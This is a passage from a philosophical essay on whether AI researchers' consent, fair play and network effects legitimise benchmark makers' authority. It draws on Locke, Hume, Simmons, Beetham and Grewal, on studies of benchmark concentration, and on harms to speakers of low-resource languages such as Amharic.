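On this account, a laboratory that signs an entry form has expressly consented to a contest's rules, and a student who downloads the test questions has tacitly consented to them. The claim about the student is hard to believe. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, objects that Locke's traveller may not know he is consenting to anything, and that nobody can give binding consent by accident. He thinks taking a benefit may well create an obligation, but one based on fairness or gratitude, which Locke mistook for consent.

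Hume had made a related objection in the eighteenth century, in *Of the Original Contract*. He thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but that hardly any government had it. He argued that a person can tacitly consent only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Such a man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard. For Hume, the nearest thing to true tacit consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country whose government and laws he already knows.

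Hume also saw why consent becomes rarer as an institution ages. If one generation died before the next appeared, as with silkworms, each could choose its government afresh. But human generations overlap, so newcomers have to fit in with the arrangements they find. Similarly, new students enter a research field every year to find the standard tests in place, and it suits almost everyone if they use them. That is a good reason to keep a shared test for a while, but it doesn't depend on any student having agreed to the test.

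### Two researchers

Simmons defines consent as intentionally and voluntarily giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. In consenting, you also take on an obligation not to interfere when they use that right.

In his main example, a company chairman announces that the next compulsory board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have tacitly consented and must attend on Tuesday. Their silence counts as consent because they knew the chairman was asking for it, had a reasonable time to object, knew how to object and when that time ended, could object easily, and would not have suffered badly for objecting. If objectors had to perform a back handspring, or would lose their jobs and go to prison, silence would not count as consent. Being nervous of the chairman, or worrying that he might not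 offer a lift to the station, would not release them from the obligation to attend.

Although Simmons wrote these conditions for silence, they are also a fair test of whether reporting a score could express consent, because he allows that almost any act can do so if convention gives it that meaning. Suppose a researcher named Ruth reports a score in the week a new reasoning benchmark comes out, and Daniel, a doctoral student, reports one five years later because reviewers expect it.

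Ruth had a clear occasion to consent if she filled in an entry form saying that the maker would rank her model, publish the result and exclude anyone who cheated, because the form told her what she was agreeing to. If she just downloaded the questions and put her score in a paper, nobody asked her to agree to anything. Nobody asked Daniel either, since a reviewer who writes "please add results on this benchmark" is asking him for a score, not for his acceptance of the maker's authority.

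Joseph Raz objects that people can consent without intending to take on a duty. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* recounts his example, from *The Morality of Freedom*, of a park where a notice says that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. People go in to enjoy themselves, not to acquire obligations. For Raz, a person consents if she believes that her behaviour will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because she acts in that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. A company that enters a contest purely for publicity can consent in this sense. A researcher who types a number into a table probably still does not, because she does not think it changes what the benchmark's maker may do.

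Early users sometimes get time to object. The laboratories that discussed Pallett's drafts had months to do so and obtained several changes. Ruth had a similar opportunity if the maker of her benchmark circulated a draft. For Daniel, any such period ended years ago. He can criticise the test in a paper, and the maker may fix it, but nobody is waiting for his answer before going ahead.

Ruth and Daniel can both dissent easily by leaving a row out of a table. In the first week no reviewer expects the score, so Ruth loses nothing by omitting it, but Daniel may have a paper rejected. Simmons rules out only extremely detrimental consequences for dissent, and a single rejection is probably not that bad, since Daniel can submit the paper elsewhere. But a run of rejections in the last year of his funding might end his career. So only some students in his position could refuse without extremely detrimental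 consequences.

Joseph Tussman, a consent theorist whom Simmons discusses, would be less sympathetic. He held that an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary, even when the alternative is emigration. Simmons replies that a choice can be voluntary without being a sign of consent. He adds that most people who emigrate lose their home, family and friends, which may make emigration a small disaster. A student who changes field loses much less, but he still loses years of training and most of the people who could write him a reference.

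One could also argue that Daniel chose the field and could have found out which tests its reviewers expected, like Hume's foreigner who learns a country's laws before settling there. This argument is stronger against a doctoral student than against someone born into a country. But Daniel probably chose the field for its questions and took on the tests because they came with it, and reviewers may have begun to expect this benchmark only after he enrolled. Even if he knew about it from the start, nobody gave him a chance to accept or refuse it.

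By these standards, Ruth consents if she signs the form, but Daniel does not consent. Some philosophers would require less. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which evidence can rebut. This suits benchmarks quite well. A maker could assume that entrants accept the rules until they say otherwise, and Daniel could rebut that presumption with one sentence noting that he reports the score at a reviewer's request.

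*Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. That definition would be a poor guide to whether researchers accept a benchmark's authority. The language researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed mostly distrusted leaderboards but kept making the comparisons, so anyone who read only their papers might have thought they were content.

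### What did they agree to?

Suppose Ruth did sign the form. She consented to particular actions by a particular maker, so the form's wording matters. At the least, she let the maker test her model under stated rules and publish the result. If anyone can buy the model, the maker hardly needed her permission, because people may generally test products they buy and publish what they find. Her consent matters more if the model is unreleased, or if the rules allow the maker to disqualify her.

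Later revisions are a harder case. The maker may replace faulty questions, change the metric or release a new version, as ARC Prize does. Ruth can agree to decisions that nobody has made yet. Simmons thinks people can consent to be governed by whatever a majority decides. If the form says that the maker may revise the test, Ruth has accepted the kinds of changes a reasonable reader would expect, such as correcting wrong answers. It would be a stretch to say that she has also accepted a test of something else under the same name.

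Locke's theory can accommodate this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, he applied the test of consent both to a government's founding ("originating consent", in John Rawls's terms) and to its continuing performance ("joining consent"). On this model, a benchmark's maker can't rely forever on the agreement it got at launch.

Most of a benchmark's power comes from how customers, journalists and reviewers use its scores. Ruth knew that other people would use hers and probably hoped they would, since a high score attracts customers. But expecting these uses is different from authorising them, and she could not authorise most of them. For example, she had no rights over Daniel's papers to give to his reviewers. She consented most clearly to the measurement itself, which least needed her consent. Even the consent she could give may not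 be valid if the benchmark's maker hid something that would have changed her mind.

### Consent as a public act

Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, sets a less demanding standard for consent and gives it a smaller role in legitimacy. In his view, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that both the powerful and their subordinates hold beliefs that justify those rules, and that the subordinates have shown consent through a public act, such as signing a contract, swearing an oath or voting. All three contribute to legitimacy, and each is a matter of degree.

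A public act of consent commits the person who performs it, even if she acts purely out of self-interest. It can also influence outsiders, and the powerful can point to it when they want people who took no part to accept their position of power. Leaderboards can work like this. Once four well-known companies have submitted models, a fifth will probably take the ranking seriously, and the benchmark's maker can show critics the list of participants.

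But full participation can't make up for failures elsewhere. If ARC Prize broke its own rule on the cost of a run, as it seems to have done for GPT-6 Astra, every entrant having joined willingly would not fix that. Rules can also lose the support of shared beliefs. Beetham's example is British elections, in which voters still believed that parliament should represent them, but the voting rules produced results further and further from the votes cast. A benchmark is in a similar position if its scores keep rising after researchers have stopped believing that they track the ability in question, even if everyone is still submitting models.

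In Beetham's view, motives matter for some public acts. A contract binds people whatever their reasons for signing, but attending a rally involves no promise, so it lends a regime less support when people attend to advance their careers. Reporting a benchmark score in a paper is more like attending a rally than signing a contract, and many researchers do it partly because it helps them get published.

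Beetham also points out that existing power shapes the choice to consent. A worker can choose between employers, but usually can't choose to do without one. Similarly, Daniel may be free to pick any of three accepted benchmarks but not free to go without one. Once his paper includes the score, reviewers have one more reason to expect it from the next student, so his choice strengthens the arrangement that limited his options.

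Beetham's account can't settle whether a benchmark's maker has a normative right to its power, because Beetham, as a social scientist, judges power by the beliefs and conventions of the society concerned. AI researchers could have a convention that every reported score counts as a vote for the benchmark's authority, though there is little sign that they do. Even if they did, that wouldn't show the convention was fair to Daniel.

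### What users owe one another

Daniel may have obligations to other users even though he never consented. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that people who restrict their own freedom under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play. On Simmons's account, Rawls's duty applies to a just scheme that benefits its members, requires each of them to give something up, and would still benefit someone who did not do her part. Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme must do her share.

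Shared benchmarks fit this description fairly well. Laboratories give something up when they run the same test under the same conditions, publish disappointing scores and keep the test questions out of their training data. In return, they all get results they can more or less trust. A laboratory that trained its model on the questions would be relying on the others' restraint to make its own score look impressive.

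Doing little damage would not excuse a cheat. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. Someone who waters her lawn anyway treats the others unfairly.

Robert Nozick thought that this principle would let people impose obligations on others without asking. In his example, the residents of a neighbourhood find a public address system and assign each adult a day to play records and tell stories over it. One man has sometimes opened his window and enjoyed the broadcasts. When his turn comes after 138 days, Nozick says he surely does not have to give up his day, since he might have preferred all along to have neither the entertainment nor the duty. A group of laboratories could similarly publish useful benchmark scores for a year, then tell a small university team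 which had glanced at a few of them that it owed two weeks of computing time for a run of its own.

Simmons answers that fair play binds only people who accept a benefit, not everyone who receives one. He describes another neighbourhood, with polluted tap water, which votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it and refuses to pay, but later goes to the well at night and takes water home. He has not consented, and could openly say so while taking the water, but he owes his share because he went out of his way to take the benefit.

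The university team that glanced at some scores is more like the man at the window. Daniel would be like Jones if he saved weeks of work by copying eight rival methods' scores from the leaderboard to show that his own method was better. He would owe it to the people who produced those scores to test his method under the same rules and report the result honestly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* notes that Simmons's distinction makes it hard to base a general duty to obey the law on fair play, because people can't avoid benefits such as safe streets. A leaderboard is much easier to ignore, so fair play may explain the duties of benchmark users better than those of citizens.

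Hart's argument gives less support to the maker's authority, because the obligation is to the others who have cooperated. The maker may be one of them, having done much of the work, but this would entitle it to a fair return, such as credit in papers, and not to set whatever terms it likes. Simmons also thinks that people who benefit less owe proportionately less. A student working on a language the benchmark leaves out may get nothing from it, and would then owe nothing.

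The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) describes another complaint, that fair play favours the existing arrangement even if people would have gained more from a different one. The worry is serious for benchmarks because an early test can become the standard before anyone has tried a better one. The usual reply is that people who owe their share may still try to change the scheme. Daniel could report his score and argue in the same paper for replacing the test.

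### How far real consent reaches

If Ruth signed the form, she gave the maker some legitimate power over her. If her model does badly, the maker may publish the score even if she no longer wants it to. She can't withdraw from the contest just because she dislikes the result, since she agreed not to interfere. But she can decline to enter next year. Locke thought that express consent to a government lasted for life, but signing a contest's entry form is not a lifelong commitment.

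Her consent covers only herself, or the laboratory if she signed on its behalf. Locke held that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement, because a grown son is as free as his father was. Similarly, even if every researcher in a field had signed in the benchmark's first year, the maker would still not have Daniel's consent.

A benchmark maker who wanted newcomers' consent would have to ask for it. The philosopher Harry Beran proposed that states formally ask their members to accept or refuse an obligation to obey the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who refused could leave, secede or live in a territory reserved for dissenters, though critics doubt that such options would make acceptance voluntary. Conferences could try a much less demanding version by letting authors decline an expected benchmark with a short explanation and telling reviewers not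 to hold it against them. If reviewers respected this rule, authors who still reported the score would come much closer to consenting. ACL 2021's advice to reviewers was a partial version of this rule.

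## When does using a benchmark stop being a free choice?

Even if Daniel's reviewers stopped asking for the expected benchmark, he might still have to use it, because the people whose methods he wants to beat all reported their scores on it. Nobody is threatening him, and he could be in this position without anyone having decided that he should use the benchmark.

### Network power

David Singh Grewal calls this pull network power. In *Network Power* (Grewal, 2008), a talk about his book of the same title, he argues that a shared standard, such as a language or a system of measurement, becomes more valuable as more people use it, and that as it spreads, its rivals can lose so many users that they stop being real options. Most people who learn English as a second language do so for what Grewal calls extrinsic reasons, meaning because other people speak it and not because of anything about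 English itself.

He thinks a standard can pass a "threshold of inevitability", after which it no longer depends on whoever spread it. Once non-native speakers mostly learn English from one another, to talk to one another, it would remain the world's common language even if the United States disappeared. Likewise, people might keep using a benchmark after its maker has stopped believing in it.

Grewal has described the choice to join a network in different ways. In the talk, he says that network power is compatible with consent, and even driven by it, since each person decides to join. In the book, according to Stefano Guzzini's review, *Network Power* (2009), he calls such a choice free but not voluntary, because people make it deliberately but would lose too much by keeping to another standard. Grewal's earlier article, *Network power and global standardization* (2005), goes further and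 denies that the choice among standards is genuinely free. In all three accounts, people can agree to join a network without having had a say in which one became dominant. Brown (2010), another reviewer, highlights a passage in which Grewal says that individuals consent to circumstances determined by other people's choices.

So a researcher could meet Simmons's conditions for consenting to a benchmark and still have had no workable alternative to it.

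Grewal's main example is a treaty that failed. In 1995 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began negotiating a Multilateral Agreement on Investment. In an interview, Public Ethics Radio's *David Singh Grewal on Network Power* (2009), he says that the negotiators assumed other countries would join later, and that Brazil and a few others attended as observers. Some negotiators explained that they were bargaining only among OECD members to get a "high-standards" agreement. Developing countries would then have joined one at a time, on terms the rich countries had already settled, because they needed the capital. Each would have joined voluntarily, but without a viable alternative. Grewal points out that the treaty could have become the world's investment standard without worldwide deliberation. Protests helped end the talks in 1998, before any country had joined on those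 terms, so the example explains a mechanism but isn't evidence of harm.

In the interview, Grewal distinguishes standardization, in which the people likely to need a standard create it together, from harmonization, in which newcomers conform one by one to a standard that already exists. The laboratories that discussed Pallett's drafts in 1986 were doing something like standardization, while a laboratory that adopted the same tests a few years later was harmonizing. So a benchmark's first users may have negotiated its terms, but later users can only accept or reject them.

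He worries about harmonization only when it distributes gains and losses unfairly or wears away identities and cultures that people value. Benchmarks often raise the first worry. For instance, a university group pays about as much as a large company to run an expensive test but gets much less publicity from the result.

Wong, in *David Singh Grewal's Network Power*, calls it a "pedestrian observation" that standards gain power as their networks grow. Guzzini also finds little new in Grewal's separate ideas, though he thinks Grewal does well to combine them. More interestingly, he objects that Grewal treats people as choosers and leaves out habit. Much benchmark use is probably habitual. A student who inherits her laboratory's testing script, with its six benchmarks, may never have compared them with any others. Network power might explain why the script contains those six, but it doesn't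 describe her own thinking.

Power as Grewal describes it can also be impersonal, which seems to conflict with Lazar's view that only agents exercise power. But the pull of a popular benchmark gives power to whoever controls it, and Grewal says this is true whether or not they wanted that position.

### Two benchmarks

A small example shows how people who all choose sensibly can end up with the worse of two tests. Suppose that a field has two reasoning benchmarks. Benchmark A has some badly written questions, so on its own merits it is worth 2 to each researcher. Benchmark B is better and is worth 5. Each also lets its users compare results, which is worth 10 times the share of the field that uses it. If a share $s$ uses A and everyone else uses B, the two are worth

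$$V_A = 2 + 10s \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_B = 5 + 10(1 - s).$$

A newcomer does better with A when $2 + 10s > 5 + 10(1 - s)$, that is, when A's share $s$ is above 65%. If A came out first and everyone already uses it, a newcomer gets 12 from A and only 5 from B, so she picks A, and so does everyone after her. If they all used B, each would get 15.

Unlike the experts in the herding model, everyone here knows that B is better, so they would learn nothing new from a damning audit of A.

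The field could gain by switching to B together, but a partial switch can leave everyone worse off. If 35% of researchers move to B, both tests are worth 8.5 to their users, down from 12 when everyone used A. Beyond that point B is the better choice and others should follow, but its users do not get back to 12 until 70% of the field uses B, which could take a long time. Established laboratories have also tuned their methods to A. If retuning makes switching worth 2 less to such a laboratory, it will not move until 45% of the field uses B.

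This is why Grewal thinks escaping a dominant standard usually takes collective action. He gives the example of Hebrew, which people revived as a spoken language through a shared political commitment. It would have made little sense for one person to start speaking it alone.

The 65% threshold depends on how much a researcher values comparison. If comparison is worth $n$ times a test's share of users, instead of 10 times, she picks A only when

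$$s > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{2n}.$$

This gives 65% at $n = 10$ and 100% at $n = 3$. For anyone with a lower $n$, A isn't worth choosing however many others choose it. The same benchmark can therefore be almost unavoidable for a doctoral student but easy for an engineer to ignore.

The example also assumes that each researcher uses only one test. A laboratory can often run both, which economists call multi-homing. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017), a paper on the economics of standards, describes this as one way to deal with incompatible standards, along with converters and coordinated switches, though sunk costs can make all three difficult. Multi-homing is much easier with benchmarks than with languages, because a second set of written questions may take only an afternoon to run, while a second language takes years to learn. Researchers could report A and B side by side until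 B had enough results to be used alone. This is harder when a single run costs more than $10,000, as it did when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra. Researchers also have to keep using A until the changeover is complete.

### Do researchers crowd onto a few tests?

If network power matters in practice, a few tests should dominate and new ones should have trouble finding users. There is good evidence of both from an earlier period. Koch, Denton and colleagues (*Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, 2021) studied how researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020, based on Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers. They divided the papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and measured how concentrated dataset use was within each task with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A coefficient of 0 means that the papers on a task use all its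 datasets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one.

By 2020 the Gini coefficient for the median task was 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimated that it had risen by about 0.11 in five years, after adjusting for each task's size and age, though the increase was smaller in language research. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, supplied the datasets for more than half of the 43,140 uses, and the Gini coefficient for institutions had passed 0.80.

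Researchers were making new datasets for specific tasks, but mostly using well-known ones made for other tasks. In the typical task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made specifically for it. Yet in more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of the papers that used datasets relied on ones from other tasks. In image generation, only about 7.5% of papers tested their methods on data designed for image generation.

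That is what Grewal's account would predict, but there are more innocent explanations. The well-known datasets may have been better. Some are built from medical records or logs from self-driving cars, which few institutions have. Koch and colleagues add that a community has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good. A Gini coefficient therefore doesn't show whether a field is stuck with its benchmarks or has sensibly agreed on them.

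*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) examines who makes the influential tests for language models, using a public registry of 248 benchmarks. It scores each benchmark by how often researchers had cited it and how many programmers had starred its code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, then divides the score among its authors' institutions. The paper calls the result "authority", though it measures attention and not anyone's right to be followed. Three of the 424 institutions held nearly half of this authority, and the Gini coefficient was 0.89. The United States, China and Britain produced 83% of the benchmarks. The leading institution had about 31% of the authority, whereas the most prolific developer had made about 17% of the models, so influence over tests seems to be more concentrated than the production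 of models.

The 0.89 figure calls for some caution. The paper gives almost the same number, 0.889, for a different quantity, in a chart that counts benchmarks by country. Its check on whether older benchmarks distort the result starts from 0.675, and the adjusted versions range from 0.58 to 0.65. Cebrian and colleagues also used a language model to infer where each author worked, and they did not merge different names for the same institution. Attention is clearly concentrated by any of these figures, but it is hard to say exactly how much.

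They also simulated what might spread this attention more widely. At each step, a new evaluator either publishes a benchmark or picks an existing one, preferring popular tests but avoiding overused ones. When nobody published a new benchmark, one came to dominate, however strongly the evaluators disliked overuse. Concentration fell sharply once the chance of a new benchmark reached about one in 10,000 at each step. Each run had 10,000 steps, so that is about one new benchmark per run, which seems too few to have such a large effect. The researchers whom Koch and colleagues studied had made plenty of new datasets and still concentrated on the old ones. Koch and colleagues doubt that encouraging people to build more datasets would be enough, and want funding for less wealthy institutions to build good ones.

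### Or do developers each pick their own?

Company announcements, however, seem to show that developers still have a choice. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

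These developers don't seem bound by a shared standard. More than half of the announcements left out even the most popular test. Developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that included LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a test of coding, and some called it a test of reasoning. Developers had helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

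Benchmark use can be both concentrated and fragmented, with a few tests reported by every company and most reported by only one. Suppose that ten companies each report ten tests, four that they all share and six that no other company uses. Of the 64 tests reported, 60, or 94%, are reported by only one company. But the four shared tests account for 40% of all the results reported, and they are the only tests on which a customer can compare all ten companies. The real numbers are less tidy but follow a similar pattern. Baack and colleagues found that 74.5% of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge.

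The studies also count different things. Koch and colleagues counted the datasets that researchers used in papers, mostly before chatbots became popular. Cebrian and colleagues measured who gets attention for making tests. Baack and colleagues recorded which tests companies chose to advertise. Together they suggest that some groups have more freedom than others. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but others are unlikely to adopt it unless it comes from one of a few institutions. Large developers can report the tests on which their models do well and leave out the rest. A researcher who wants to compare her work with other people's has to use the benchmarks they used.

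The developers' freedom to choose which tests they report also has disadvantages for other people. According to *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering*, several incompatible standards can be useful when users want different things, but are wasteful when users want much the same thing and gain a lot from sharing one. A company that sells medical software and one that sells coding tools may have good reasons to report different tests. But someone choosing between two general chatbots needs results for both on the same test, and a developer whose chatbot would do worse has no reason to provide them.

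Criticism does not seem to drive developers away from a popular test. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that report. The test was new that year, so its use might have grown even faster without the criticism. Still, developers kept using it, much as people in the example keep using A despite knowing about its bad questions.

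### What leaving costs

In academia, researchers who stop using a standard benchmark can miss out on a publication. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them. One leader of a research team said an academic paper that does not beat the benchmark will not get published. A doctoral student said the goal in academia is "to just push the number higher". These are two people's impressions, and conferences do publish papers that set no records. But a student who believes the team leader will act as if the claim were true.

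Some researchers face this disadvantage without objecting to any benchmark, because they are working on an idea that scores badly at first. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, argue that the whole field loses when this happens. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became useful for another. For example, bones that once formed part of the jaw now help mammals hear. Ideas can also become useful for a new purpose, but only if someone has kept working on them.

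Machine translation is one example. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. The statistical systems had been tuned for years, so anyone with a different approach had to invent it and then catch up on tuning before it scored respectably. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) had a similar history. It appeared in 1997, attracted little notice for about a decade while the field preferred support vector machines, and later ran in voice assistants used by huge numbers of people.

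Every idea in these examples eventually succeeded, so the examples show that benchmarks may delay good ideas, but not that benchmarks end them. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the ideas that were abandoned for good. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will matter. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show how much the field has lost.

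The low scores were also partly deserved. Neural networks in the 1990s lacked the data and computing power that later made them work. Once these were available, a single ImageNet contest did much to convince the sceptics. Reviewers also don't always insist on high scores. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks learn by competing, did not claim to produce better images than existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference, but it was accepted and became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

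Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they suggest that conferences score papers in several ways and accept the best from each list, so that a very original paper could get in with a mediocre result. In the two-benchmark example, an author would then depend less on comparison, so B might be a sensible choice long before most of the field had moved to it.

### Who can leave

The people Hardy and colleagues interviewed in product development and policy were much less tied to public benchmarks. One engineer was building tests for particular industrial uses because he thought public ones ignored what users value most. A scientist working on safety features needed tests based on his company's policy, which no public benchmark covered. The chief technology officer of another company had found no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, so his company checked its models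 by hand. One software developer said he had never seen anyone base a decision about launching a product on a benchmark.

The two-benchmark example can explain their freedom. A private test has no other users, so its value lies entirely in what it tells the company. Say that is worth 5, and the company values comparison at 2 times the share of users. A public benchmark that everyone uses, but that is worth 2 on its own merits, then gives the company only 4, so it should use its own test. A doctoral student who values comparison at 10 times the share would get 12 from the public benchmark and 5 from a private one. Comparison matters more to the student because reviewers judge the student largely by a table of results, while customers judge the company's product by using it.

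All 19 practitioners still used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it launched. Private tests also have drawbacks, since outsiders can't check them and a small company may be unable to pay experts to write good questions. Hardy and colleagues found participants for the September 2024 interviews partly through their own contacts, so the study shows that some practitioners can do without public benchmarks but doesn't show how many do.

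Leaving is easiest for people whose reputation does not depend on the score. In November 2022, for example, Yale Law School announced that it would stop supplying data to the annual U.S. News & World Report law school rankings. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 of the roughly 190 ranked schools eventually withdrew. Yale had been in first place since the annual rankings began, so it could be fairly sure that good students would still apply.

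The schools argued that the rankings penalized them for doing worthwhile things. For example, U.S. News did not give full credit for graduates whose schools were paying them to do public-interest work. It also rewarded high entrance-test scores, which encouraged schools to give scholarships to applicants with high scores instead of those who needed the money most. Some schools had made these complaints for years while still sending in their data, and any school could have done the same.

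U.S. News continued to rank every school, including those that had withdrawn, because the American Bar Association requires law schools to publish much of the relevant data. But within about two months, U.S. News announced that it would give full credit for school-funded fellowships and rely less on surveys of reputation. In the rankings it published in May 2023, the weight of academics' opinions of other schools fell from 25% to 12.5%, while the weight of graduates' employment rose from 14% to 33%. Yale shared first place with Stanford, which had also withdrawn.

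U.S. News said it had consulted more than 100 deans and other law school representatives, so the boycott may not have been the only reason for the changes, but the timing suggests that it mattered a good deal. The schools that left obtained better terms for those that stayed, including schools that could not have risked the same protest. But the boycott did not reduce the publisher's power to rank law schools, because applicants still wanted a single list and U.S. News still produced it.

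Leading AI developers are in much the same position as Yale. If several of them refused to report a benchmark and publicly explained why, its maker would have a strong reason to fix it. The maker could also keep testing any publicly available model, just as U.S. News kept ranking Yale. Daniel has no such influence. If he leaves the benchmark out of his paper, its maker will probably never know, and he can't safely leave it out until his reviewers stop looking for the score.

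## Can researchers' adoption justify a benchmark's effects on people who did not adopt it?

Daniel at least knows that the benchmark exists. Suppose that Hana, a nurse in Ethiopia, uses a chatbot to translate English drug leaflets into Amharic for her patients. The company that built the chatbot was aiming for high scores on tests that hardly cover her language. She has never heard of those tests, and nobody who adopted them asked her. Even if every AI researcher had signed an entry form like Ruth's, they would have consented only for themselves.

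The other arguments from adoption don't help much here. A shared test is useful to people who want to compare methods, but Hana isn't trying to compare them. Experts' choices may be evidence that a test is good, but mostly that it is good for their own work.

Consent best justifies authority over groups that people join. In *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014, reprinted from 1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young says that a contract is a suitable model for associations such as clubs, companies and universities, because people set them up and usually choose to enter them. She considers it a poor model for social groups, such as a people or an age group, because people find themselves already in them. Contest entrants form a loose association, but Amharic speakers are a social group, with no body that could have accepted a benchmark on their behalf.

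Hana is both a user of AI products and a speaker of a language that popular tests leave out. Benchmarks also affect annotators, the people who write and label the questions. Annotators agreed to do a job, often for low and unstable pay, but doing that job doesn't mean they agreed that the finished test should rank anyone's models. A laboratory that never reports a score on an expensive benchmark because it can't afford to compete may still lose attention to the laboratories that do.

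### From a list of tasks to a weak product

A series of ordinary decisions can lead from a benchmark's list of tasks to a bad translation of Hana's leaflet. The first is what to test. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), the ten best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 out of 15 task categories. For 160 languages with few resources, there is typically only one benchmark, covering one to three tasks. The Ge'ez script, used to write Amharic, appears in only one to three benchmarks.

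Next, a developer decides what data to pay for. Branford and Kraft point out that data is expensive to obtain, label and filter, so a company has little reason to collect material from regions that would not improve its scores. If a language counts for a share $w$ of a benchmark, and new data raises a model's accuracy in that language by $\Delta a$ points, the overall score rises by

$$\Delta S = w \, \Delta a.$$

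Suppose that $1 million would raise a model's accuracy by 1 point in English, where it is already good, or by 20 points in Amharic. On an English-only test, the developer would gain 1 point by spending the money on English and nothing by spending it on Amharic. If Amharic made up 5% of the test and English the rest, the developer would gain 0.95 points from English or 1 point from Amharic. Whoever chose the test's tasks may therefore have influenced how well the chatbot translates Hana's leaflets, probably without thinking about it.

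The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. The report attributes the advantage of English mainly to training data from Western sources, and adds that benchmarks skewed towards English worsen the inequality.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested safety filters, the programs that catch harmful requests and answers, for use in African languages. Every family of filters did best in English, where one scored 98.56 out of 100. A hospital that bought the filter after seeing only this score would overestimate how well it protects people who write in an African language. The hospital would have trouble finding a more relevant score, because *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* counted only about 25 pairings of a safety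 dataset with a language, almost all for better-resourced languages.

How badly a model serves Hana depends on what she asks it to do. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Amharic as in English. The models it tested had notably more trouble translating into African languages. A developer who tested Amharic only on topic sorting would therefore have seen no problem.

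Hana probably has her mediocre Amharic chatbot thanks to progress on English tests, and she is probably better off with it than with none as long as she can check its work or ignore it. She is no longer better off if her hospital dismisses its interpreter because of the chatbot's high scores, none of which tested Amharic.

Testing more languages is feasible. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) combined existing datasets to test models in 100 to 200 languages, depending on the task, covering 80–95% of the world's speakers. Ensuring quality is harder. Branford and Kraft note that the better-known multilingual tests are usually translations or adaptations of English ones. A test translated into Amharic can still contain questions about American tax forms.

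### What experts can settle

Researchers might reply that choosing tasks is a technical matter they know most about. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues against this by comparing benchmarks with IQ tests.

Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how she responds to new evidence and also praises her for it. Some psychologists have tried to remove the evaluation by defining intelligence statistically. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a hidden factor, *g*, to explain this. But somebody still has to choose the tasks (one test has up to 15), and researchers have long worried that *g* might vary with the selection. To show that the tests measure something important, psychologists point out that scores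 predict education, jobs and health, but these outcomes matter because people value them.

The history of IQ tests also shows how acting on a score can help make it true. Binet and Simon developed the first one in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. If children with low scores get fewer resources, they will probably do worse later, and the test will seem to have predicted it. Similarly, a developer that tests mainly in English will improve its model's English, attract English-speaking customers, and conclude that English was the right language to test.

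SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark from 2019, averages a model's scores on eight tasks into one measure of progress towards "general-purpose" understanding of English. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite critics who think its makers chose the tasks largely for convenience. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer HELM, a later benchmark that Bommasani helped build, because its makers say openly that they selected tasks for their social importance and that the selection is incomplete.

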